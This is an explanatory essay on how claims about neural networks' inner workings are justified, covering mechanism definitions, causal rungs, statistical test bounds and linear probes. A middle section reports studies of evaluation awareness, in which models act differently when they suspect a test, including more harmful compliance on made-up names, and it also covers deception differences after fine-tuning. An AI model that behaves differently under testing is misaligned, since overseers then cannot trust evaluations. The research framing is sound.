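# How beliefs about the workings of neural networks are justified

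## Five kinds of claim about a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by an automatic training procedure, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone can give a network an input and see its output, but it is harder to find out how the network gets from one to the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, have published many claims about this, such as that a network "encodes" some fact, that one of its parts "detects" repeated words, or that a certain group of parts is "the circuit" for a task. These claims differ a good deal in how much they assert, and so in how much evidence is needed to justify them. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, studies how much evidence a claim needs and of what kind. The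 philosophy of science also has an older literature on what it means to explain something by a mechanism.

### What is inside a trained network

The networks behind chatbots are language models. A language model takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each word or fragment of the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them. After the last layer, it uses the list at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next word.

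Attention heads and MLP neurons do most of the computation within a layer. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. For each word, it computes how much to draw on that word and on every earlier one, then adds in a transformed mixture of the numbers at those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, applies a fixed non-linear function, and adds back a fixed pattern of numbers scaled by the result. The weights are the numbers that define these operations. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers that the parts compute on a particular text, so they change with the input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers often study, has about 124 million weights and twelve layers, each with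 twelve attention heads.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can calculate every activation exactly, for any input. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. But running GPT-2 small on one short sentence takes something like a billion multiplications, and a full record of them does not show which ones decided the answer and which would have gone much the same way for any sentence. This is one reason people still call these systems opaque.

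In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook define opacity as a lack of knowledge of a system's "epistemically relevant elements", meaning any robust patterns that underlie its behaviour and bear on what the inquirer wants to know. By that definition, a system can be opaque even to someone who has all its weights. Programmers choose the architecture (the number of layers and how they connect), but nobody designs the division of labour among the parts, which emerges in training.

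The parts that the programmers did choose are not always the right units either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't correspond to any clear function. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* makes the same point about single neurons, since each performs simple arithmetic that doesn't by itself show what the neuron contributes to the whole.

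Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to show how the missing knowledge can be useful. Researchers could make CLIP classify an apple as a phone by sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on the apple. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and that highlighting the label as the influential part of the image did not explain why the network relied on it. The explanation was that some neurons inside CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

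### One sentence, five claims

Many language models, including GPT-2 small, complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person would do the same, since John is giving the drink and Mary is the only other person mentioned. One could make five claims about such a model, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The model answers correctly. On this sentence, and on others built like it, it gives the name that occurs once a higher probability than the name that occurs twice.
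2. A layer carries the information which name is repeated. From the activations of, say, layer 6 alone, one could tell that it is John.
3. A component matters to the answer. Changing what a certain attention head computes makes "Mary" less probable.
4. That component does a particular job. The head copies the name that occurs once to the end of the sentence, where the next word has to come out.
5. These parts, so organised, carry out this algorithm. Some heads find the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and others again copy the remaining name into the answer.

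The claim that the model answers correctly is behavioural. It concerns only which outputs go with which inputs, and would stay true if someone replaced the network with a lookup table that gave the same answers. The other claims on the list concern the inside of the network. The claims about a component's job and about the algorithm are fully mechanistic because they state what the parts do. The claim about the algorithm also states how the parts fit together. Researchers have proposed a circuit roughly like this for GPT-2 small.

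The claims are ordered by how much there is to establish, but the later ones don't always imply the earlier ones. A layer could carry the information about the repeated name in a model that gets the answer wrong, or in one that gets it right by another route and never uses that layer's information. Philosophers who ask whether language models have beliefs have also insisted on the distinction between carrying information and using it. Williams and colleagues report the argument that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it, so that the state drives behaviour that fits its content.

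A component may matter to the answer without dealing specifically with names. Some heads keep the numbers in a range that later layers can handle, and damaging one of them would disrupt the answer to this sentence and to most others. Even a correct account of what one head does is not enough to identify the algorithm. Suppose the head does copy a name to the end of the sentence, and earlier layers determine which name it copies. Those layers might pick out the name that occurs once or the name that comes first, and in this sentence both are Mary.

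Each of the five claims also has a scope, which authors often leave unstated. A claim may hold for this one sentence, for sentences that fit the same template, or for every text in which somebody gives something to somebody.

### Justification, defeaters and the strength of evidence

A person is justified in believing a claim when their evidence gives them good enough reason to think it true and nothing else they know cancels that reason. A belief can be true without being justified, as when someone correctly guesses that a certain head copies names. A careful experimenter can also be justified in believing something false.

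Epistemologists call anything that cancels a reason for believing a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. If the claim is that the model picks the name that occurs once, a run of sentences on which it picks the other name is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the reason doesn't support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a classifier identifies the repeated name from layer 6 almost without error, but the repeated name turns out to be the second of the two in every sentence used to train and test it. The classifier may have been detecting word order, so its success is no longer a good reason to think that layer 6 carries information about repetition, though it may still do so. Undercutting defeaters are more common in interpretability, where the usual worry about a result is that it has a less interesting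 explanation.

One can say how strong a piece of evidence is by comparing two hypotheses. Let H1 and H2 be the hypotheses and E the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H1 is true, divided by the probability of E if H2 is true:

P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence does not discriminate between them, however impressive it looks. The further the ratio lies above 1, the more strongly E favours H1, and below 1 it favours H2. Bayes' rule, in what statisticians call its odds form, then gives the effect on belief:

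P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

In words, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Let H1 be the hypothesis that the model outputs the name that occurs once, and H2 the hypothesis that it outputs the name that comes first. On the original sentence both rules yield "Mary", so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the correct answer gives no reason to prefer H1. The rules yield different answers when the names at the start are reversed, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". If a model following H1 answered "Mary" here 95 times in 100, and a model following H2 only 5 times in 100 (invented figures), then a "Mary" would have a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of H1. Someone who began by thinking H2 twice as likely as H1 (odds of 1 to 2) should end with odds of 9.5 to 1 in favour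 of H1, a probability of just over 90 per cent if these are the only candidates.

H1 and H2 are seldom the only possible hypotheses. "The model outputs the name of whoever is not giving the drink" fits both sentences as well as H1 does, but a likelihood ratio between H1 and H2 will not reveal this alternative. Running a hundred more sentences with the same structure and multiplying by 19 each time would be right only if the results were independent given each hypothesis, and results from near-copies of one sentence are hardly independent.

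Defeaters fit into the same scheme. An undercutting defeater moves the likelihood ratio of the old evidence back towards 1, and a rebutting defeater is new evidence with a ratio below 1. Nobody can put exact figures on most interpretability results, so the formula is useful mainly as a reminder to ask how probable the result would be if the claim were false.

### What makes something a mechanism

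The strongest kind of claim about the Mary and John sentence is that there is a mechanism. Biologists use that word constantly, and philosophers of science began to define it with some care in the 1990s. Most later writers start from the definition in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which is that mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The paper's standard example is a signal passing between nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its electrical state. The cells and molecules are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Part of the organisation is that the two cells lie close enough together for diffusion to work.

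Many rival definitions followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a "minimal" one that many philosophers now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. This definition drops the requirement that a mechanism work regularly, so that it can include mechanisms that work only once. It keeps parts, activities and organisation, which all have clear counterparts in a neural network. The parts may be attention heads, neurons or directions in activation space, the activities are what these parts compute, and the organisation is which parts feed their output to which others.

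A mechanism's parts are organised, which distinguishes it from what philosophers call an aggregate. If forty heads each raised the probability of "Mary" a little, independently of one another, their joint effect would be only a sum. The algorithm claim asserts more, namely that the copying heads do what they do because of what the heads that find the repeated name have done. Machamer and colleagues offer a useful way to find gaps in such an account. In a diagram of a mechanism, A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say which activity. An arrow from a "repeated name" head to a "copying" head leaves a gap until someone can say what passes along the arrow and how it alters the copying.

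Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon it explains. A head that belongs to the mechanism for the Mary and John sentence may have no place in the mechanism for adding two numbers. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Living things have mechanisms within mechanisms, from organs down to ion channels, and no single level is the real one. They think researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Researchers can still be wrong about a proposed part, because it may not support the predicted interventions.

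The definitions so far depend on the idea of a cause. The account that suits experiments best comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, he counts one part as a cause of another if we could alter the second by altering the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes causes, on theories of this kind, as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". A barometer falls before a storm, but holding its needle up by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, even if we can read the repeated name from some activations, they are a cause of the answer only if altering them would alter the answer.

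Critics object that it is hard to say what makes a statement about an unperformed intervention true, and that the account focuses too much on what could have happened and too little on what did. Both objections are somewhat weaker for neural networks, because an experimenter can perform the intervention, undo it, and run the same sentence again. Woodward also required the causal relations in a mechanism to be modular, meaning that one can intervene on any of them without disrupting the others. This requirement, which the minimal definition leaves out, carries over less easily to neural networks because the way people train them does not guarantee modularity.

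### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal inference, sorts questions about causes onto a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association, is about whether A and B go together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, the counterfactual, is about whether B would have been different in a particular case had A been different. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to interpretability, with the rule that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

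To gather associational evidence about the Mary and John sentence, an experimenter might run a few thousand sentences of the same type, half repeating John and half repeating Mary, record the activations at layer 6, and find that a simple classifier can tell the two halves apart. This would show that the repeated name is decodable from layer 6, but not that layer 6 computes which name is repeated or that later layers use this information. Neither would follow even if the activations at layer 6 predicted the model's answer, because something in an earlier layer could affect both the activations and the answer, much as air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm.

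To reach the rung of intervention, the experimenter has to change something. Joshi and colleagues describe a test on a sentence similar to this one. The experimenter runs the model on a second sentence with the names swapped, takes the activation of one attention head (head 6 in layer 9) from that run, and substitutes it for the head's own activation in the original run. In Pearl's notation, the quantity of interest is P(answer | do(head := new value)), where "do" marks a value the experimenter has imposed. If the answer shifts from one name towards the other, then intervening on this head changes the model's answers under the conditions tested. The result does not show that the head is the mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. Further tests are needed to show whether the result holds for sentences with a different structure.

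Changing the input sentence also counts as an intervention. The experiment with John and Mary reversed is therefore on the same rung as the one with the swapped activation, even though the experimenter didn't look inside the network. The rung depends on what the experimenter did, not on how deep in the network the claim reaches.

A counterfactual claim concerns only one run, for example that a model which answered "Mary" would have answered "John" if a particular head had taken its other value. A claim of necessity is also counterfactual when it takes the form "without this head, the model would not have answered Mary here". Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. One infers from the observed case all the background conditions that produced it, changes the one thing in question, and then works out the result with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues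 argue that ordinary activation swaps perform only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are interventional claims in counterfactual wording.

That argument seems too strict for claims about activations themselves. In medicine, the background has to be inferred because much of it can't be observed in the patient. For a language model, an experimenter has the full background in the weights, the prompt and, where the program picks words at random, the seed of the random number generator. Running the same sentence again with one activation replaced therefore gives the true counterfactual for that activation. The difficulty returns for claims about more abstract variables. "Had the model registered Mary as the repeated name, it would have answered John" refers to a variable that is not in the file of weights. Testing this claim requires a hypothesis about which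 activations represent the variable and what should stay fixed when it changes. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when swapping activations in a transformer amounts to a counterfactual test.

Claims about a component's job and about an algorithm usually belong on the top rung, because Joshi and colleagues place verbs like "computes", "performs" and "encodes" there, as well as the definite article in "the circuit". Even evidence from the right rung may not be enough, because several mechanisms can fit it equally well, a problem called identifiability.

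Joshi and colleagues rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, giving each claim one rating for the rung of its method and one for the rung of its language. The language was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score, or in 47.0 per cent if phrases that may be mere convention are not counted as overstatement. Papers that report circuits had the highest rate. The study was a pilot, and its figures are uncertain. A language model made the original ratings, seven models that rated the claims independently agreed only moderately, and people adjudicated about 25 of them. Hedges did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", which many researchers use to mean only that information can be decoded from that part of the network.

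## What behavioural tests can justify

The claim that the model answers correctly is the only one of the five claims about the Mary and John sentence that researchers can justify without looking inside the network. The evidence comes from running the model on a sample of inputs and counting the correct answers. Statistics gives exact limits on what such a count supports, under conditions that are often hard to meet for current language models.

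### From a sample to a rate

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The tester first has to define "like" by specifying a distribution, which states which inputs are possible and how probable each one is. The distribution could cover every sentence that fits one template, with two names from a list of 200, or whatever users type into a chatbot in a given month. The tester then draws inputs at random from the distribution, runs the model on each, and uses the share of right answers to estimate the share over the whole distribution.

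An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far off this estimate is likely to be. Let p be the true rate, p̂ the rate in a sample of n independent draws, and t any margin of error. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which for 1,000 items is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points either way. A tester who finds 900 right answers among 1,000 can place the true rate between 85.7 and 94.3 per cent, using a method that is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 items.

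The draws have to be independent. If the tester picks ten templates at random and fills each with a hundred pairs of names, and the model's success depends almost entirely on the template, then the thousand sentences give little more information than ten independent draws, for which the margin is 43 points.

Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true rate is, which makes it loose when failures are rare. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model doesn't fail in 3,000 trials, the rule bounds its failure rate at about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the one-sided Hoeffding inequality would give a bound of 2.2 per cent.

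By the same rule, the stronger claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million requires three million trials without a failure, because 3/n has to equal 1/1,000,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures daily.

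### Reliability without understanding

Nothing in these calculations refers to the network. They depend only on random draws from the stated distribution and on correct marking.

Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs. This view is called reliabilism, and Alvin Goldman gave it its best-known form in 1979. Someone who sees a cup on the table in good light is justified in believing that it is there, even if they know nothing about retinas. Sampling and scoring is also a reliable process, and it has the advantage that we can calculate how reliable it is. A person who accepts a model's answers to the kind of questions it gets right 99 times in 100 is also forming beliefs by a reliable process, whether or not anyone knows how the model works.

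Critics object that someone who relies on a dependable process may have no reason to think it dependable, in which case the resulting beliefs would be no better than guesses from that person's point of view. This objection applies to a user who trusts a chatbot without having seen any test results, but hardly to the tester, who can cite the sample and the bound.

Reliabilists also have to say which process produced a belief, since every belief comes from many at once. A glance is an instance of looking, of looking in dim light, and of looking in dim light at something that moves, and these differ in reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it also arises in model testing. An answer about the dose of a drug for a child belongs to both "answers to medical questions" and "answers about children's doses", and a model could be right 98 per cent of the time on the wider class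 and 70 per cent on the narrower one. Stating the distribution of test questions settles which rate the test has estimated, but it leaves open which rate applies to the next question somebody asks.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a test on examples held back from training as a "behavioral guarantee, or contract" about future data from the same distribution. The guarantee does not cover other data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on ink marks that doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis very well in the photographs used for training and testing, but in practice the network would be given lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

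Any network trained to predict well on those photographs would learn to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in cases where the training data allow a good solution but do not single it out. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The values β = 0.5 and D = 5 fit as well as β = 0.4 and D = 10, since both give 0.3. Yet the first pair implies that about 23 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40 per cent. In the two forecasts that D'Amour and colleagues plot, the peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

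They found the same pattern in the neural networks of the time. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Average accuracy on held-out photographs was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, where their scores were nearly equal, two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the images.

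A hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, likewise did about equally well at judging how similar two sentences are, but differed widely in how far their judgements followed gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Language models with the same test score can behave differently. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, sometimes makes a model misbehave well beyond the subject of those examples. Researchers often measure this by asking the model eight standard questions and reporting the share of its answers that a judge marks as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports on 104 fine-tuned versions of eight models, among which 1,317 pairs had identical scores. When the researchers measured eight kinds of behaviour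 separately, the largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28, four times what measurement error would explain. The paired models differed most often in deception. Some of these differences may be due to the method of comparison, because the single score is an absolute rate while the eight measures record the change from the model before fine-tuning.

We can still test a particular network. Anyone who cares about pixelated images can sample some and get a new bound for that network. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such stress tests, which break the score down by subgroup, deliberately change the distribution, or compare matched inputs that differ in one respect, such as the order of "Mary" and "John". But a stress test covers only the changes that somebody thought to try.

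### Test items that the model has seen

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model was fixed without regard to the sample. Language models learn from text collected on the web, where many test sets also appear, sometimes with their answers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test items were in the training text, and the model reproduces all 300 answers but gets 60 per cent of the other 700 right. Its score is 72 per cent, from which the formula gives a true rate between about 68 and 76 per cent, although the model would get only 60 per cent of new questions right. Learning that the items were in the training text is therefore an undercutting defeater for the inference from the score to the true rate.

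A milder version of the problem arises when developers try many versions of a model on one test set and keep the best. Part of the winner's lead is probably luck with those items. To correct for this and cover k versions at once, one replaces ln 40 in the formula with ln(40k). For 100 versions and 1,000 items, the margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points. No such formula exists for memorised items, because nobody can say in advance how much they inflate the score. The usual remedy is to write new items after the training data have been collected and keep them off the web.

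### Models that can tell a test from real use

Test inputs often have features that real inputs lack, such as invented company names or an unrealistically tidy dilemma. If a model's behaviour depends on those features, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, even if the tester runs many items. Researchers call a model's ability to tell test inputs from real ones "evaluation awareness", usually without making any claim about consciousness.

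Recent models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. These scores partly reflect the transcripts themselves. Among the real-use transcripts, differences in which model wrote the replies explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, and they did not study whether models act on that recognition.

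Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tested three models on 150 harmful tasks, each written in two versions, one with a real name and one with an obviously made-up name. A typical pair asked for a forged academic transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The models could comply by calling a document-generating tool, so a text search could detect compliance. All three complied more often when the name was made up. QwQ-32B complied with 36.2 per cent of requests with real names and 69.7 per cent of those with made-up names. That gap is too large to be chance, as Hoeffding's margin for 150 independent items is 11 points. A tester who used only made-up names would have nearly doubled the estimate of how often QwQ-32B complies when the name is real.

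A forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist harms nobody, though, so the models in this comparison may have been responding to the lower stakes and not to signs of a test. Abdelnabi and Salem therefore also altered the models while keeping the tasks the same. They trained a simple classifier to use the models' activations to distinguish passages of written reasoning that mentioned being tested from passages that did not. Then they changed the weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the classifier had found. The table gives the percentage of tasks carried out, with real names first and made-up names second.

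| Model | Unaltered | Pattern weakened | Pattern strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 / 69.7 | 28.8 / 53.0 | 56.3 / 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 / 37.5 | 41.8 / 68.0 | 22.2 / 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 / 20.8 | 9.3 / 15.4 | 27.5 / 40.2 |

In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, strengthening the pattern made the models comply more, even with real names. In Qwen3, weakening it doubled compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that reasoning about tests had made Qwen3 less likely to take harmful actions. The edit may also have damaged its refusals more generally. They allowed the weakening edits to be up to five times as strong as the strengthening ones, and Qwen3's compliance also rose slightly when they strengthened the pattern.

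Other studies have found that models behave better when there are signs of a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that control robots, includes hazardous simulated tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned suspecting a test, and in 39 per cent of the rest. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that prompt suspicion may be those with the most blatant hazards. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far a model's own values bias its answers, avoids that problem with an experiment. Adding one sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias.

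Tests can overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, which makes sense if models respond to different features of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes these features. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do if they had consequences, so the test overestimates misbehaviour. If the model instead treats the situation as a check on its conduct, it may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates misbehaviour. A tester who knows only that a model can recognise tests therefore doesn't know which way to correct the result.

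A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the inference from test to deployment only when the suspicion comes from features that real use lacks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work at Britain's AI Security Institute, makes this point about high-stakes tasks that look like tests because nobody yet gives such tasks to a model. If the same tasks turn up in deployment, they will look like tests there too, and the rate measured in testing will still apply.

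Testers sometimes read the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but finding none is weak reassurance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one earlier study in which inserting or removing such mentions changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. It also cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations, picked up in training, may make models act more safely in tests even when they don't mention testing.

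### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Even when test and use share a distribution, three million trials is a lot. Jones and colleagues need far fewer because they extract more information from each one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one on another attempt. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they can compute it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never gives that answer.

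The forecast concerns the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one query in n has an elicitation probability at or above it. The method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a sample of 1,000 queries the top one in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in n. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, producing the harmful answer one time in ten. A tester who had looked at one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

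The power law comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. It holds if the elicitation probabilities, suitably rescaled, have a common type of tail called Gumbel. Jones and colleagues fitted the curve to the ten highest values in each sample and tested it on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Over all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A tenfold error is small compared with the range these probabilities cover, but large for anyone deciding whether to release a model, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

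The rule of three assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, so it needs millions of trials. The forecast needs fewer because it makes an assumption about that shape, which can only be partly checked against the sample. If a rare phrase reliably produced the harmful answer, but no query in the sample resembled it, the ten highest values would not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it. Their largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, well short of the billions of queries in real use.

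### What a perfect record leaves open

Suppose a model has passed all three million items in the safety tests it has been given. It might behave safely on all inputs, or only on inputs with features that identify them as tests. Both hypotheses predict a pass on every item, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for the whole record. More items of the same sort would tighten the bound on the failure rate in tests, but they wouldn't help distinguish the hypotheses. Inputs without those features would, but a tester can't always tell which features the model responds to. Even a record that covered every possible input wouldn't establish the mechanism, since networks with the same behaviour can run different algorithms.

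The second hypothesis requires the network to distinguish tests from real use internally. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can read this distinction from a model's activations, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for models of different sizes and designs. The absence of the distinction would have been strong evidence against the second hypothesis, but its presence is much weaker evidence in favour because, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes, experiments suggest that representing the distinction and acting on it can vary partly independently.

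## What a probe shows about a model

The classifiers that use a model's activations to distinguish tests from real use are probes. Researchers have trained probes for many other properties, such as a word's part of speech, the state of a game board and whether a request is harmful. When a probe works well, the result directly supports a claim like "layer 6 carries information about which name is repeated", and even that claim needs care. Researchers often make the stronger claim that the model "represents" or "knows" the property.

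### How to train a probe

Take the experiment in which a classifier tells from layer 6 which name is repeated, and let the model be GPT-2 small. The experimenter gives each sentence a label y, which is 1 for John and 0 for Mary. Running the model on a sentence yields h, the list of 768 activations at the last word after layer 6. The most common kind of probe, a logistic regression, estimates the probability of the label from h:

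p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 768 weights, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. The function σ converts w·h + b into a number between 0 and 1. A standard algorithm adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model does not change. The experimenter then scores the probe on sentences not used in the fitting.

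A probe of this kind, called a linear probe, depends on h only through w·h. It therefore ignores any change in the activations at right angles to w, and its score can stay the same while the layer changes a good deal. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four language models and applied them unchanged to later models that developers had trained from those four. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This helps people who monitor models with probes, but it also makes a steady score poor evidence that the inside of a model has stayed the same.

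### Information and access to it

It is tempting to think that a network adds information about the repeated name as it goes along, so that later layers contain more of it. They can't. For fixed weights, the activations h are a function of the input text X, and a theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the text and the weights can compute h, so any guess that h makes possible is also possible from the text.

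The text of the Mary and John sentence already determines which name is repeated, so no layer can contain more information about this than the text does. The same is true of facts about the world. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, so in the information-theoretic sense the wording determines the truth value, although a reader needs to know some geography to work it out. A probe's accuracy measures how easily a given kind of classifier can extract the answer from a layer, and this can change from layer to layer.

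The kind of probe therefore matters. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property computable from the input. If layer 6 preserves enough to reconstruct the sentence, a large neural network used as a probe could reconstruct it and find the repeated name by itself. Its accuracy would then reflect the probe more than GPT-2. Most researchers prefer linear probes for this reason, since a weighted sum can't compute much on its own.

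The accuracy of a linear probe can depend on how the experimenter labels the property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a well-known case, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify stones as black or white were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the experimenters relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth layer. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, but the translation reverses with every turn, and a single weighted sum can't represent that reversal. An experimenter who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network contained no simple record of the board. A failed probe therefore shows only that the experimenter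 could not find the property, as labelled, with that kind of probe in the part of the network examined.

### What a high score is worth

Let H1 be the hypothesis that the model uses the repeated name to produce its answer, and H2 that it doesn't. Suppose a probe would score highly with probability 0.95 if H1 is true and 0.8 if H2 is true (both figures are invented). The second figure is high because the names are in the text anyway and layers pass on much of what they receive. The likelihood ratio for a high score is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, so a high score should raise someone's probability for H1 from 50 to 54 per cent.

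Now suppose the experimenter adds a control that a model would rarely pass if H2 were true, and this lowers the probability of the result under H2 from 0.8 to 0.3. The ratio rises to 3.2 and the probability of H1 to 76 per cent, although the probe is no more accurate than before.

One simple control is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, and a probe that scores well may be detecting only those. To prevent this, Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts in which the same words appear in harmless requests ("How can I kill a Python process?") and harmful ones ("How can I kill a person?"), and tested them only on types of prompt that were not used in training. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20,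 and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes were apparently detecting something beyond vocabulary, but part of it was whether a prompt sounded harmful.

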